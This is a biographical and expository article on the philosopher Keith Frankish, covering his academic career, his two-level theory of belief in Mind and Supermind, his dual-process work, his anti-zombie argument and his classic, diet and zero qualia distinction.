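# Keith Frankish: career and main works in the philosophy of mind

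## Education, academic posts and editorial work

Keith Frankish is a British philosopher of mind who lives and works in Crete. His earlier work is about belief. He argues that the word "belief" covers two kinds of mental state, one at a non-conscious level of the mind and the other at a conscious level that depends on it. His later work is about consciousness. He argues that experiences do not have the private, felt qualities they seem to have, such as the blueness of a blue sky or the hurtfulness of a pain. He thinks people believe in these qualities only because introspection, the mind's awareness of its own states, misleads them. He calls this view illusionism. In an interview with The Creative Process, *Is Consciousness an Illusion?*, he said that he is "probably best known" for his work on consciousness, although his doctorate and first book were both about belief.

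Frankish uses the term "folk psychology" for the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs and desires. For example, if a woman sees a blue sky and leaves her umbrella at home, her neighbour might say that she believed it would stay dry and didn't want to carry it. The neighbour can give this explanation without knowing anything about her brain. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether anything in her brain corresponds to the neighbour's description.

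When the philosopher Nigel Warburton interviewed him for *The best books on Philosophy of Mind*, Frankish used the example of seeing the sky. Light reaches a woman's retinas, and nerve impulses travel to her brain and produce a certain brain state, which makes her believe that the sky is blue and be ready to say so. In principle, a neuroscientist could trace every step. Physicalism is the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical or follows from what is physical, so for a physicalist a full enough account of these steps leaves nothing out.

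Many philosophers think it leaves out the main thing, which is what the blue looks like to her. They hold that her experience has a felt blueness that only she can know and no instrument could detect. Perhaps blue looks different to her neighbour. Philosophers call such qualities qualia (singular quale) or phenomenal properties. Phenomenal consciousness is consciousness understood as having qualia. If it exists, somebody has to explain how what Frankish describes to Warburton as a "spongy, pinky-grey mass of nerve cells" could give rise to it. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers named this the hard problem of consciousness.

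Illusionists reject the problem. On their view the woman sees the sky, knows that she sees it and may well enjoy it, but there is no further inner blueness. When she attends to her own experience, her brain represents its own very complicated activity as a simple felt quality, and she takes that representation at face value. The view's name is easy to misread, and Frankish has worked to correct the misreading. On the podcast Sentientism, in the episode *Is Your Suffering An Illusion?*, he complained that people know him as the man who thinks consciousness is an illusion, and added, "I don't think that". By an illusion he means something real that is not the way it seems, whereas in a hallucination there is nothing there at all. He therefore accepts that the experience of the sky is real but denies that it has the private quality it is supposed to have.

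### The Open University and Sheffield

Frankish started his first degree in his late twenties at the Open University, a British institution that teaches adults at a distance and requires no prior qualifications. He had already read a great deal on his own and had taught himself some Latin and ancient Greek to read the classics in the original. His courses covered literature, ancient history and philosophy, and for a while he considered becoming a classicist. In the Sentientism interview, he singled out a course on "Reason and Experience". He also said that nobody can really teach themselves science, whereas philosophy "can only be taught by self-education".

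He moved to the University of Sheffield for an MA, which he completed in 1996. He studied there with Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who builds large theories of how the mind works from results in experimental psychology. Frankish wrote his dissertation on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between belief and opinion. For Dennett, people share beliefs in the basic sense with animals. To say that a dog believes there is food in the bowl is to describe a pattern in how it behaves. An opinion, by contrast, requires language, because it is a sentence that a person has accepted as true, whether or not she acts accordingly. Someone can sincerely hold the opinion that flying is safe and still grip the armrests. Frankish's later division of belief into two kinds clearly draws on this distinction.

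Frankish met Dennett in the same year. He told The Creative Process that Dennett was already an "intellectual hero" of his, and over the following decades Dennett became a friend and a source of encouragement. The five books on the mind that Frankish chose for Warburton included Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* and one by Carruthers.

Frankish stayed at Sheffield for his doctorate, on a British Academy studentship. Carruthers and Christopher Hookway, a specialist in American pragmatism, supervised it. In his thesis, he argued that folk psychology already assumes a mind with two layers, and the thesis became the book *Mind and Supermind* in 2004. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, dates the degree to 2003, by which time Frankish had been teaching for several years.

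Frankish also began teaching at Sheffield, as a Temporary Lecturer in 1997 and then as a Teaching Assistant in 1998–9, according to his University of Crete faculty page. He taught courses on mind, language and action. He was closely involved in the work of the Hang Seng Centre for Cognitive Studies, a Sheffield research centre directed by Carruthers that brought philosophers together with psychologists and other scientists of the mind. This was probably as good a training as Britain offered for someone with his interests. His first book and much of his later work draw on experimental research on reasoning.

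In 1999 he returned to the Open University, this time as a lecturer in philosophy at its main campus in Milton Keynes, and he became Senior Lecturer in 2008. Open University students work mostly at home from materials written by the academic staff, so much of a lecturer's work there is writing. According to the University of Sheffield's profile, *Dr Keith Frankish*, he worked on many of the philosophy courses through the 2000s, wrote a textbook on consciousness and directed a research group named Mind, Meaning, and Rationality. In 2006 he helped to organise a conference in Cambridge on dual-process theory, the psychological theory that there are two kinds of reasoning, one fast and automatic, the other slow and controlled. The conference led to the volume *In Two Minds* (2009).

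The textbook, *Consciousness*, appeared in 2005. The Open University's free online course *Introducing Consciousness*, which its acknowledgements credit to Frankish, also shows how he teaches the subject. Although Frankish is a convinced physicalist, the first set reading comes from *The Conscious Mind* (1996), in which Chalmers argued that no physical account could explain consciousness.

Frankish has continued to write introductory texts. The University of Sheffield lists an introductory book for Routledge's series The Basics as work in progress. Frankish also wrote the introductory chapter *Consciousness is not what it seems* for a 2025 collection. It starts with René Descartes's conviction that he could doubt everything except the contents of his own mind, a sensible starting point because an illusionist has to overturn that conviction.

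While working at the Open University, Frankish was also Director of Studies in Philosophy at Robinson College, Cambridge, from 2000 to 2003. A director of studies at a Cambridge college oversees its undergraduates in a particular subject, advising them on their courses and arranging their small-group teaching.

### Crete, and three titles

In 2008 Frankish took extended leave from the Open University and moved to Crete, where he was a visiting researcher in the University of Crete's philosophy department for 2008–9. He formally resigned his Open University post in 2011 and has since worked through affiliations with three universities.

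He has been a Visiting Research Fellow at the Open University since 2011 (some documents give the title as "Visiting Senior Research Fellow"). The university's *Visiting Academic Policy* (2024) sets out the current terms. The university pays visiting academics only approved travel expenses, and gives them an email address and use of the library. A first attachment normally lasts no more than three years, but the faculty can renew it without limit. Each visitor needs a sponsor inside the faculty, agreed objectives and a short annual report. The duties are research and related activities, according to the *Visiting Academic General Conditions of Service*.

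Frankish has been an adjunct (non-permanent) professor at the University of Crete since 2010. He teaches on the master's programme in Brain and Mind Sciences, which the university runs with FORTH, a national research foundation. The programme started in 2003 and involves the medical school as well as computer science, physics, psychology and philosophy. The University of Crete's *Study Guide for the Master's Program in "Brain & Mind Sciences"* (2026) lists him among the faculty for 2025–26, under his Sheffield title.

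This degree's compulsory core course has six modules, including one on philosophy of science and philosophy of mind that carries the same credit as the one on molecular and cellular neuroscience. A student who fails the philosophy module and then the September resit has to leave the programme. Students can also spend three months or more with a research group in philosophy of mind, as others do in a laboratory. Most of the students Frankish teaches in Crete are therefore heading into brain science, which suits his aim of persuading scientists to stop looking for qualia.

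The University of Sheffield announced on its *News* pages on 11 May 2017 that Frankish was joining the philosophy department as Honorary Reader, and on 31 May 2022 that he was to be Honorary Professor, a title he still holds. In the British system, a reader ranks just below a professor. "Honorary" means that the university recognises someone's standing and wants a working connection without employing them. Practice varies a little between universities. In a typical arrangement, described on the University of Manchester's *Honorary appointments* page, honorary staff belong to a school and carry a staff card, but they are not employees and usually receive no pay. When Frankish became Honorary Reader, Sheffield expected him to take part in research in the department and to help supervise doctoral students and students on its MA in Cognitive Studies. On his promotion in 2022, he called the department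 "my philosophical home".

Frankish's career has been unconventional, but he does not present it as a sacrifice. In the Sentientism interview he said that he had moved "more to the edges" in leaving British academia for Greece, and added, "I think it freed me". He could put his energy into things he thought important, including some that "wouldn't have got so well rewarded in the formal academic structures". This is his own view in hindsight, but the dates fit it reasonably well, since most of his editing and nearly all of his work on illusionism came after 2008. British universities compete for money partly on the strength of the original research their staff publish, and edited handbooks and introductions for beginners count for little in that competition. However, his first book, his textbook and the conference on dual-process theory all came from the years when he had an ordinary job,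 so the formal structures had hardly stopped him working.

In June 2012, Frankish and Maria Venieri, a philosopher at the University of Crete, held a three-day conference, "Phenomenality and Intentionality", at the Historical Museum of Crete in Heraklion. Intentionality is the way thoughts and perceptions are about things. Greece was deep in its debt crisis, and in the press release, *Leading Philosophers Arrive in Crete to Debate Consciousness* (2012), Frankish wrote of funding cuts and overworked, underpaid staff. At the conference, Michael Tye and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey represented physicalism, while Chalmers and Howard Robinson spoke for dualism, the view that physical processes in the brain cannot explain consciousness.

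### Books and series as editor

Frankish has edited more books than he has written. Apart from *In Two Minds*, the first he edited after moving to Crete was *New Waves in Philosophy of Action* (2011), with Jesús H. Aguilar and Andrei A. Buckareff. It collects new research papers and belongs to a series that Palgrave Macmillan set up to give younger philosophers a platform. Philosophers of action ask how things people do, such as raising an arm, differ from things that merely happen to them, such as an arm jerking upwards, and what part intentions and reasons play in the difference. This subject is close to Frankish's own, since folk psychology is mainly a way of explaining actions.

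According to the World of Books list *Books by Keith Frankish*, Frankish edited both Cambridge Handbooks with William M. Ramsey, a philosopher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. Ramsey, like Frankish, questions common assumptions about the mind. In *Representation Reconsidered*, he asks whether many of the inner "representations" in theories of the mind represent anything. *The Cambridge Handbook of Cognitive Science* (2012) is a survey for students and for researchers from neighbouring fields. Its chapters, each by a specialist, cover the foundations of the science, topics such as perception, reasoning, language and consciousness, and newer research, including the idea that thinking extends beyond the brain into the body and its surroundings.

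*The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) follows a similar plan. It covers the history and philosophical foundations of the field, the main ways of building an intelligent system, and particular abilities such as learning and language. It ends with robotics, artificial life and ethics. The book describes the field as it stood before large language models.

The chapter on ethics, "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, has stayed relevant longer than much of the rest. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who were among the earliest writers on the dangers of very capable machines, begin with a mundane case in which a bank's software for judging mortgage applications disadvantages black applicants, although nobody has told it their race. They argue that people must be able to inspect such systems. They then discuss machines that might deserve moral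 consideration, and propose that if two beings work in the same way and have the same conscious experience, it makes no moral difference that one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. The last part concerns machines far more intelligent than people. An illusionist can accept the principle about silicon, but will want to know what "the same conscious experience" means if there are no qualia.

Frankish has also edited journal issues, favouring a format in which one long article sets out a position and many other authors respond to it. He used it for the 2016 issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* that brought illusionism to wide attention, and again in the same journal in 2023, with the French philosopher François Kammerer. Their opening article, which PhilPeople lists as *What Forms Could Introspective Systems Take?*, proposed asking what forms introspection could take in any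 mind, natural or artificial, and along which dimensions those forms might differ, instead of the usual question of how it works in humans. Some of the fifteen responses criticised the programme itself, others tested it against existing theories of human introspection, and others applied it to animals and current AI systems.

His largest ongoing editorial job is editing Elements in Philosophy of Mind, a Cambridge University Press series. Each Element is longer than a journal article but much shorter than a standard academic monograph, and in it one or two specialists introduce a topic and usually argue for their own view. As series editor, he decides which topics need such a book and finds people who can write it.

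## Mind and Supermind: two kinds of belief

Frankish worked on the main idea of his first book, *Mind and Supermind*, for years before Cambridge University Press published it in September 2004. He published two papers on the idea in 1998. The abstract on PhilPeople shows that one of them, "Natural language and virtual belief", already treated one kind of belief as a commitment to reason from certain premises. According to the University of Sheffield, his doctoral thesis described a non-conscious mind supplied by biology and a "virtual" conscious mind that consists of a person's own reasoning and commitments.

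Jack Marley-Payne illustrated the problem some years later in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. Ben hears that roadworks will close the bridge he takes to work. He thinks that he'll have to go the long way round, and he would say so to anyone who asked. But when he drives to work, he sets off for the bridge as usual, without leaving any extra time. Ben believes that the bridge is closed if we judge by his words, but that it is open if we judge by his driving.

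Philosophers have usually looked for a single answer in such cases because they take "belief" to name a single kind of state. In the introduction to *Mind and Supermind*, Frankish calls this the unity of belief assumption. Philosophers who make it accept that beliefs vary, but they define the varieties in terms of one core notion. They treat a conscious belief, for example, as an ordinary belief that its owner has a further belief about. Frankish thinks there are two core notions. He compares the concept of belief to the everyday concept of memory, which psychologists kept but divided into long-term, short-term and other kinds, each with its own function.

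The distinction between two kinds of belief bears on whether science should keep the concept at all. Many philosophers hope that a mature science of the mind will keep it, but others, discouraged by decades of dispute over what beliefs are, have concluded that science should drop it. Frankish suspected that some of these disputes lasted so long because the two sides were describing different things.

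### Sorting the contrasts

Beliefs differ in several ways. Some are conscious, but a woman going downstairs in the dark believes that there is another step below her without thinking about it. She may be fairly confident that the plumber will come on Tuesday, but she simply believes that Paris is in France. When she looks out at the rain, she automatically believes that it is raining, whereas a juror who has heard two days of evidence has to make up her mind. Animals can have simple beliefs, but it is hard to see how a creature without language could believe that inflation will fall next year.

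Frankish argues that these contrasts coincide. Beliefs that people hold without awareness also tend to come in degrees, form without deliberate effort and require no words. He finds a matching division in reasoning. Some of it is best described by Bayesian theory, the mathematics of how confident people should be and how they should act on that confidence, while the rest follows the step-by-step rules of classical logic.

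| | Basic belief | Superbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Non-conscious | Conscious |
| Strength | A matter of degree | All or nothing |
| Origin | Passive | Often active |
| Language | Not needed | Usually involved |
| Reasoning | Probabilistic | Classical logic |
| Nature | Disposition to behave | Premising policy |

In the chapter *Divisions in folk psychology*, Frankish admits that these contrasts don't force anyone to accept two kinds of belief. Someone who thinks there is only one kind could explain the contrasts away or call them superficial. Frankish claims only that a theory with two strands accounts for them particularly well, so a lot depends on whether the strands are as separate as they look in the table.

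### From dispositions to policies

On Frankish's account, a basic belief is just a disposition to behave in certain ways, and having one implies nothing about how the brain stores the information. A man who is almost certain that a frozen pond will bear his weight walks straight across and lets his children follow. If he is only fairly confident, he keeps near the edge.

A belief of this sort explains an action much as a window's brittleness explains why it broke when a stone hit it. The window had to be brittle for the stone to break it, but its brittleness was not an event. Frankish calls this a sustaining cause. He thinks that people also explain actions by dynamic causes, which are events that set the action off, as when a man suddenly remembers that he left the gas on and runs home. He thinks conscious belief has to be more than a disposition to explain actions in this second way.

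He found it in the work of the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who distinguished believing a proposition from accepting it. In the chapter *The premising machine*, Frankish quotes Cohen's definition, on which to accept that p is "to have or adopt a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p". A person who accepts p undertakes to include it among her premises when she decides what to do or think in some context. Frankish calls this undertaking a premising policy.

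In his next chapter, *Superbelief and the supermind*, Frankish distinguishes belief from mere acceptance with the example of Ally, a lawyer who accepts for professional purposes that her client is innocent but does not believe it. As Dominic Murphy (2005) explains in his review of the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a person with a superbelief must accept the proposition, be highly confident of it, and be ready to reason from it generally, not just at work. Frankish similarly treats conscious desires as policies of pursuing a goal.

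Frankish also built on Dennett's distinction between belief and opinion. Dennett's opinions are commitments too, but mainly commitments to say things, and Frankish complains that Dennett made them a "side-show" with no direct part in reasoning or action. Frankish also took from Dennett the idea that the conscious mind is a virtual machine, which in computing means a computer that exists only as software running on another computer. Dennett proposed that the brain, which does many things at once, runs something like a program that does one thing at a time, largely in words. In Frankish's version, the virtual machine is a "premising machine", which consists of a person adopting premises and working out what follows from them.

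Frankish had to answer what he calls the Bayesian challenge. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance of rain and minds a soaking ten times as much as carrying an umbrella. If carrying the umbrella counts as 1 unit of displeasure, leaving it at home has an expected displeasure of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she takes it. She can make this choice without believing outright that it will rain. If degrees of confidence and desire can explain all her actions in this way, flat-out belief is not needed to explain them.

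Frankish replies that flat-out beliefs work through degrees of confidence and desire. Suppose the woman has made up her mind that no trains will run tomorrow. She wants to get to Leeds, reasons that she will have to drive, and goes to fill the car. Her conscious belief about the trains and her goal of reaching Leeds correctly explain the trip to the petrol station. States she isn't aware of also correctly explain it. She is very confident that she has committed herself to the premise about the trains and that it calls for driving, and her desire to stick to her commitments is stronger than any conflicting desire. For Frankish, having the policy consists in having basic beliefs and desires like these, which is what he means when he writes that the supermind is realized in the basic mind. The two explanations are compatible, just as saying that a program sorted a list is compatible with describing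 the voltages in the chip.

The basic mind is enough for people most of the time. The supermind is slow, but it can handle problems that quicker habits can't. Because people control their conscious reasoning, they can also examine and improve it.

### Neuroscience, weak wills and self-deception

People talk about beliefs as if they were separate items. A man can learn that his sister's train arrives at six without changing his other beliefs, and he can later forget it. He can also go to the station because of that belief and not because of his belief that the station café is good. Philosophers call this separateness propositional modularity. In 1990 William Ramsey, later Frankish's co-editor on the two Cambridge handbooks, and two colleagues argued that folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity, and that this commitment is risky. In some artificial neural networks, every connection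 helps to store every piece of information. If brains turned out to work like that, they would contain no separate items, and perhaps no beliefs.

Frankish accepts that folk psychology has this commitment but thinks the supermind can meet it. A person can adopt or drop premising policies one at a time, and can act on one and not on another. Because the policies consist of basic beliefs, desires and actions, they can be separate no matter how neurons store information. He makes the same case for the concepts that beliefs contain. The defence is ingenious, but it seems mostly to replace one risk with another. If people hardly ever reasoned consciously from premises, they would have very few superbeliefs, whatever their brains were like.

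Frankish also uses the two levels to explain weakness of will, or akrasia, in which someone acts against his own considered judgement. He describes a single agent whose attitudes at one level are in tension with his attitudes at the other, whereas other philosophers, including Donald Davidson, had wondered whether such a person contains something like two agents in conflict. Suppose a student resolves to stay in and revise, then goes to the pub. As Daniel D. Hutto (2007) explained in a review for the journal *Mind*, on Frankish's account other basic desires overcome the student's basic desire to keep to his policy.

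Self-deception is a failure in how a person handles evidence. A mother may be committed to a policy of judging fairly whether her son has been stealing, but fail to carry it out because she has a stronger, non-conscious desire to be spared the answer. Hutto points out that nobody in these examples is irrational at the basic level, so he rejects the common label "motivated irrationality". The student who wakes up furious with himself still has reason to be, because he broke a commitment.

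In the last chapter, *Further applications*, Frankish calls these treatments sketches and does not argue that they are better than rival accounts. He adds a similar account of why people have special authority about their own beliefs. Someone who says "I believe that the bridge is closed" is mainly making or renewing a commitment, and she has the same authority over it that anyone has over a sincere promise. She would not have that authority if she were reporting on her basic mind.

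### The preface paradox

A superbelief is all or nothing, but it also requires high confidence, and these two features cause trouble together. Suppose a historian has written a book that makes 100 claims. She has checked them all, is 99% sure of each, and believes each one outright. Suppose also that the claims are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another no more likely. The probability that all of them are true is then

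0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

She should be only about 37% sure that the book is free of mistakes, and she sensibly apologises in the preface for any that remain. Yet the 100 claims together imply that the book is free of mistakes, so if she believes each one and reasons by classical logic, she ought to believe that too.

In a longer book with 500 such claims, the probability that all are true falls below 1%. She is then more than 99% sure that the book contains a mistake, which is at least as sure as she is of any single claim. If 99% is enough for outright belief, she believes each of the 500 claims and also believes that at least one of them is false.

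Murphy reports that Frankish offers no solution. Frankish thinks people have to live with the tension because their concept of rationality has incompatible requirements. Presumably these are to accept what follows from one's premises and to avoid relying on anything that is probably false. Murphy asks why Frankish doesn't then settle for degrees of belief. The historian would be 99% sure of each claim and 37% sure that all of them are true, and there would be no paradox.

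The question is fair, but the simpler view has a problem too. Historians don't keep track of 100 probabilities in every paragraph they write. They have to treat some things as settled and build on them, and a theory of how people think has to account for that. Frankish has a good reason to keep flat-out belief, even if he can't say how to make it consistent.

### What the reviewers made of it

Murphy mainly objects that the sorting is too neat. Frankish had written that "our degrees of confidence are not matters of immediate conscious awareness", which Murphy calls "just false". He can feel his confidence drop when he hears evidence against something he believes, and rise again when he thinks of a reply. He adds that people also attribute unconscious beliefs to one another in a flat-out way. Josefa Toribio, who reviewed the book for *Philosophical Quarterly*, agrees with Frankish that "belief"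 covers more than one kind of state. But she too doubts that all conscious beliefs are all-or-nothing, or that Bayesian models fit only non-conscious reasoning.

This seems the most damaging objection, because the case for exactly two kinds of belief rests on the contrasts coinciding. Frankish can say that what Murphy feels is a conscious judgement about his confidence, and that the confidence itself is not conscious. That would save the scheme, but such replies make a scheme hard to test.

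Murphy and Toribio wonder how much the supermind adds to Dennett's view. Toribio finds the premising machine "not that far removed" from Dennett's own virtual machine, and she thinks Frankish needed much more argument to show that Dennett's model can't explain conscious reasoning. Murphy finds the book "needlessly complex" and thinks a follower of Dennett could already say that folk psychology is neutral about the brain, without adding a second level. He dismisses the second level too quickly, because commitments that a person makes one by one give us a particular reason to expect beliefs to come as separate items, which Dennett's neutrality doesn't.

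Murphy and Toribio also complain that Frankish never explains what "realized" means. He explains more than they allow, since Hutto was able to set out the account in some detail. But Hutto objects that a person can have a premising policy only if she has basic beliefs about that policy, so her basic mind must contain beliefs about her own commitments. Those beliefs are quite sophisticated for a level of mind that is supposed to consist only of dispositions. Frankish described his austere account of basic belief as "detachable" from the rest of the theory, but Hutto doubts that it is. If talk of belief at that level is only a convenient way to describe behaviour, it is unclear what the supermind is made of. Hutto still admired the book and recommended "adopting and sticking to a policy of reading it".

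Murphy's last complaint is that "there is no science in the book", apart from two pages on autism and some references to decision theory. He thinks a philosophical proposal about the mind should be useful to scientists who study the mind.

### Dual-process theory and implicit bias

By the time Murphy's review appeared, psychologists had been working on a similar division for decades. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. Dual-process theorists hold that a fast process produces the first answer and a slow one can correct it. Many of them later assigned the processes to two systems, System 1 and System 2.

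Jonathan Evans, a psychologist at the University of Plymouth, had helped to found this tradition with a 1975 paper with Peter Wason. Evans and Frankish organised the Cambridge conference of July 2006, which was titled "In two minds: Dual process theories of reasoning and rationality", according to the University of Plymouth's page *Jonathan Evans*. They edited the resulting volume, *In Two Minds*, and wrote a history of the idea for it. Frankish also contributed a chapter of his own.

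Frankish's contribution to the field was to propose, in the talk handout *Getting to the heart of the dual-systems distinction* (2013), that agency separates the two kinds of process. Slow thinking is something a person does, like singing, while fast thinking happens inside her, like the pumping of her blood. Evans thinks the difference is whether a process uses working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about.

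The handout also describes how slow thinking might work. A person says something to herself in inner speech and attends to it. Her brain interprets the imagined words as it would words she heard, and makes their content available to all its fast, automatic systems. A question may prompt an answer, or an instruction may prompt a decision. The result sets off more inner speech, and the process repeats. It is slow because each step takes a cycle of fast processing, and it goes one step at a time because a person can rehearse only one utterance at a time.

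Murphy had asked why the supermind has to rest on the basic mind at all, when the two might have separate bases in the brain. The idea that slow thinking is made of fast thinking answers him much better than anything the reviewers found in the book, because on this view there is no second system in the brain to look for. Frankish also avoids the objection, raised by critics such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, that dual-system theories imply discrete neural bases for the two systems. He has kept to this view. In a 2023 commentary listed on PhilPeople, he proposes a "dual-process theory 3.0" in which System 1 generates and sustains System 2 thinking as well as starting it.

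The psychology gives less support to the claims about belief. An experiment that separates fast from slow reasoning doesn't show that slow reasoning uses all-or-nothing beliefs, or that these consist of graded ones. *Belief In Psyontology* (2020) draws on cognitive psychology to argue that there are both graded and all-or-nothing beliefs, but concludes that neither kind is more fundamental. Frankish treats graded beliefs as more fundamental. In *Belief through Thick and Thin*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015) also found evidence of two categories of belief in folk psychology, but their division differs from Frankish's. "Thin" belief is roughly just taking something to be true, while "thick" belief adds something such as endorsement.

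Frankish came closest to a testable claim in his work on implicit bias. His chapter "Playing Double", published in 2016 in Michael Brownstein and Jennifer Saul's edited volume *Implicit Bias and Philosophy*, argues that systematic implicit bias is a kind of belief, which can conflict with what the same person explicitly accepts. His article *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* gives the example of Jo, who sincerely says that black people are no less trustworthy than white people but consistently behaves as if they were. Jo needs a builder and has to choose between Peter, who is white, and Paul, who is black and equally well recommended. She wants the more trustworthy one, so her biased belief inclines her towards Peter. But she has also committed herself to the view that race makes no difference, which inclines her to toss a coin. She will toss it only if her desire to stand by that commitment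 is stronger than her desire for the more trustworthy builder. Frankish thinks the desire to stand by her commitment is what people call willpower.

Frankish predicts from this that reminding people like Jo of their reasons for the commitment, or priming them with ideas of integrity and self-discipline, should reduce their bias, and that encouraging them to trust their gut feelings should increase it. Murphy had asked for this sort of philosophical theory, one that psychologists can test. But Frankish reports no experiment testing this prediction, and priming studies of this kind have often failed to replicate.

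In the same article, Frankish surprisingly concedes that there is "a good chance" that Jo has no conscious belief in equality at all. She can still overcome her bias, because she unconsciously believes that she has made a commitment and wants to keep it. Carruthers, his former supervisor, had argued that if slow thinking is something people do, it involves no beliefs of its own, only inner speech and the unconscious beliefs behind it. Frankish had replied in 2012 that conscious beliefs exist as virtual states. In his 2004 account, a superbelief consisted of unconscious states like Jo's. Now those states can guide her whether or not she has a superbelief, which makes it harder to answer Murphy's question about what the second kind of belief was for.

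## From the anti-zombie argument to illusionism

Three years after *Mind and Supermind*, Frankish defended physicalism without appealing to illusionism. *The anti-zombie argument* (2007) responds to the zombie argument, which Chalmers had made central to the case against physicalism, without denying that experiences have phenomenal properties. Frankish later came to think that physicalists had to deny that they do.

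### Zombies and anti-zombies

A philosophical zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person, living in a world physically just like ours, but without any conscious experience. It swears and hops about when it stubs its toe, because its nerves and muscles do what anyone's would, but it feels nothing. In Chalmers's phrase, "all is dark inside". His argument goes like this:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
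2. If zombies are conceivable, then zombies are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, then consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

A situation is conceivable in this sense if nobody could find a contradiction in it, however well they reasoned. It is possible if the world could have been that way, perhaps with different laws of nature. The third step is the least controversial. Nobody could copy a brick wall atom by atom and leave out the wall, because the wall is those atoms in that arrangement. So if someone could copy a person atom by atom and leave out the consciousness, consciousness would have to be something more than the person's atoms and their arrangement.

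The second step looks weaker, because people seem able to conceive of water not being H2O, although water could not have been anything else. Chalmers replies that they are conceiving of a real possibility, a world where some other clear, drinkable liquid fills the lakes, and wrongly describing that liquid as water. No one could make the same mistake about pain, since anything that feels exactly like pain is pain.

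Frankish did not dispute these steps but built a second argument with the same structure. Like a zombie, an anti-zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person, but it has no non-physical properties and is still conscious.

1. Anti-zombies are conceivable.
2. If anti-zombies are conceivable, then anti-zombies are possible.
3. If anti-zombies are possible, then consciousness is physical.
4. So consciousness is physical.

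The third step follows because, if anti-zombies are possible, there is a possible world where the physical facts alone are enough for consciousness. Our world has the same physical facts, so they must be enough here too. Frankish admits that it may seem strange to infer that physicalism is true merely because someone can conceive of it, but Chalmers infers that it is false in the same way.

The two arguments can't both be sound. There is only one possible world with all the physical features of ours and nothing else, and its inhabitants are either conscious or not. If they are conscious, zombies are impossible, and if they aren't, anti-zombies are impossible. So defenders of the zombie argument have to show that the idea of an anti-zombie is contradictory. They can't do this by appealing to the conceivability of zombies, because that would be circular. They could use another argument against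 physicalism, but then they wouldn't need the zombie argument. Frankish concludes that the zombie argument is "either unsound or redundant".

Frankish claims only a stand-off because he doesn't trust his own argument either. He calls it "a tactical device" and thinks the natural lesson is that both arguments fail at the second step, where they move from what people can conceive to what is possible. He adds that a physicalist who wanted to keep that step could deny that zombies are conceivable and endorse the anti-zombie argument. But that physicalist would need independent grounds for thinking that zombies make no sense, and those grounds would probably provide a simpler argument for physicalism.

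Chalmers had already answered similar arguments by Peter Marton and Scott Sturgeon. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, he grants that materialism may seem conceivable at first glance, but says it isn't obviously conceivable in any stronger sense, since many people find it very hard to imagine that consciousness is a physical process. He adds that if conceivability entails possibility, the conceivability of zombies shows that materialism is not conceivable on full reflection.

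Frankish replies that a physicalist can say the same in reverse, starting from anti-zombies. He also thinks it doesn't matter how hard a scenario is to imagine. It is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person than that they were two people, but he counts both as conceivable in the relevant sense.

Sepetyi (2019), in *Why phenomenal zombies are conceivable whereas anti-zombies are not*, tries to find a contradiction in the idea of an anti-zombie. He argues that if subjective experiences are added to a purely physical copy of a human being, the result is no longer purely physical, so the description of an anti-zombie contradicts itself. A physicalist will reply that the experiences don't need to be added because the copy already has them. Sepetyi thinks that anyone who admits an explanatory gap between brains and experience cannot give this reply. That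 seems too quick, because someone can have no idea how a brain process could be a pain and still suppose that it is one.

Sepetyi is right, however, if "subjective experiences" means experiences involving qualities that are non-physical by definition, because no purely physical being has those. In 2007 Frankish allowed that the traditional concept of qualia might be like that, but said that physicalists don't describe consciousness in those terms. They define phenomenal properties neutrally, as whatever we refer to when we talk about what our experiences are like. Such properties could turn out to be brain states. The argument needs this modest realism about qualia because an anti-zombie has to have the same conscious experiences as we do.

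### Classic, diet and zero qualia

Frankish already had doubts about the neutral definition. On 27 July 2007, he attacked a very similar one in *Qualia: The real thing* (Frankish, 2007), a guest post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog. Its terms come from soft drinks.

- **Classic qualia** are qualities of his experience that are intrinsic, ineffable and private. They belong to the experience itself, whatever it represents; he can't put them into words; and nobody else can observe them.
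- **Diet qualia** are just the subjective feel of tasting the lemon. They might turn out to be relational, describable and public.
- **Zero qualia** are whatever properties of the experience lead him to judge that it has classic qualia. They could be entirely ordinary properties of his brain.

Physicalists usually reject classic qualia and try to explain diet qualia instead. Some say that an experience has a subjective feel because it represents the world in a certain way. Frankish asks what diet qualia have that zero qualia lack. The obvious answer is a feel, but he can't see what a feel would be if it weren't intrinsic, ineffable and private.

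A physicalist might say that diet qualia only seem to have those three features. Frankish then asks what "seem" means. If it means that diet qualia dispose a person to judge that their experience has classic qualia, then they are zero qualia under another name. If it means something more, the only candidate he can find for the extra element is what made classic qualia so troublesome. In the comments below the post, he said his target was physicalists who want "to have their phenomenal cake and eat it".

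He developed the argument in *Quining diet qualia* (2012). "Quining" is Dennett's joke verb, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, for resolutely denying that something apparently obvious exists. The journal followed the paper with a two-page commentary by Amy Kind, *Sticking to one's diet* (2012). If Frankish is right, physicalists and their opponents disagree first about what needs explaining. Anti-physicalists have to explain classic qualia, while physicalists have to explain only our tendency to believe in them.

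Schwitzgebel later tried to supply the missing middle notion in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, which defines phenomenal consciousness by example. He lists clear cases of conscious experience and clear cases of its absence, and says phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious thing the first group has and the second lacks. Frankish welcomed the definition as a good account of what a theory of consciousness should explain, but said it didn't rescue diet qualia, because an illusionist could accept it too.

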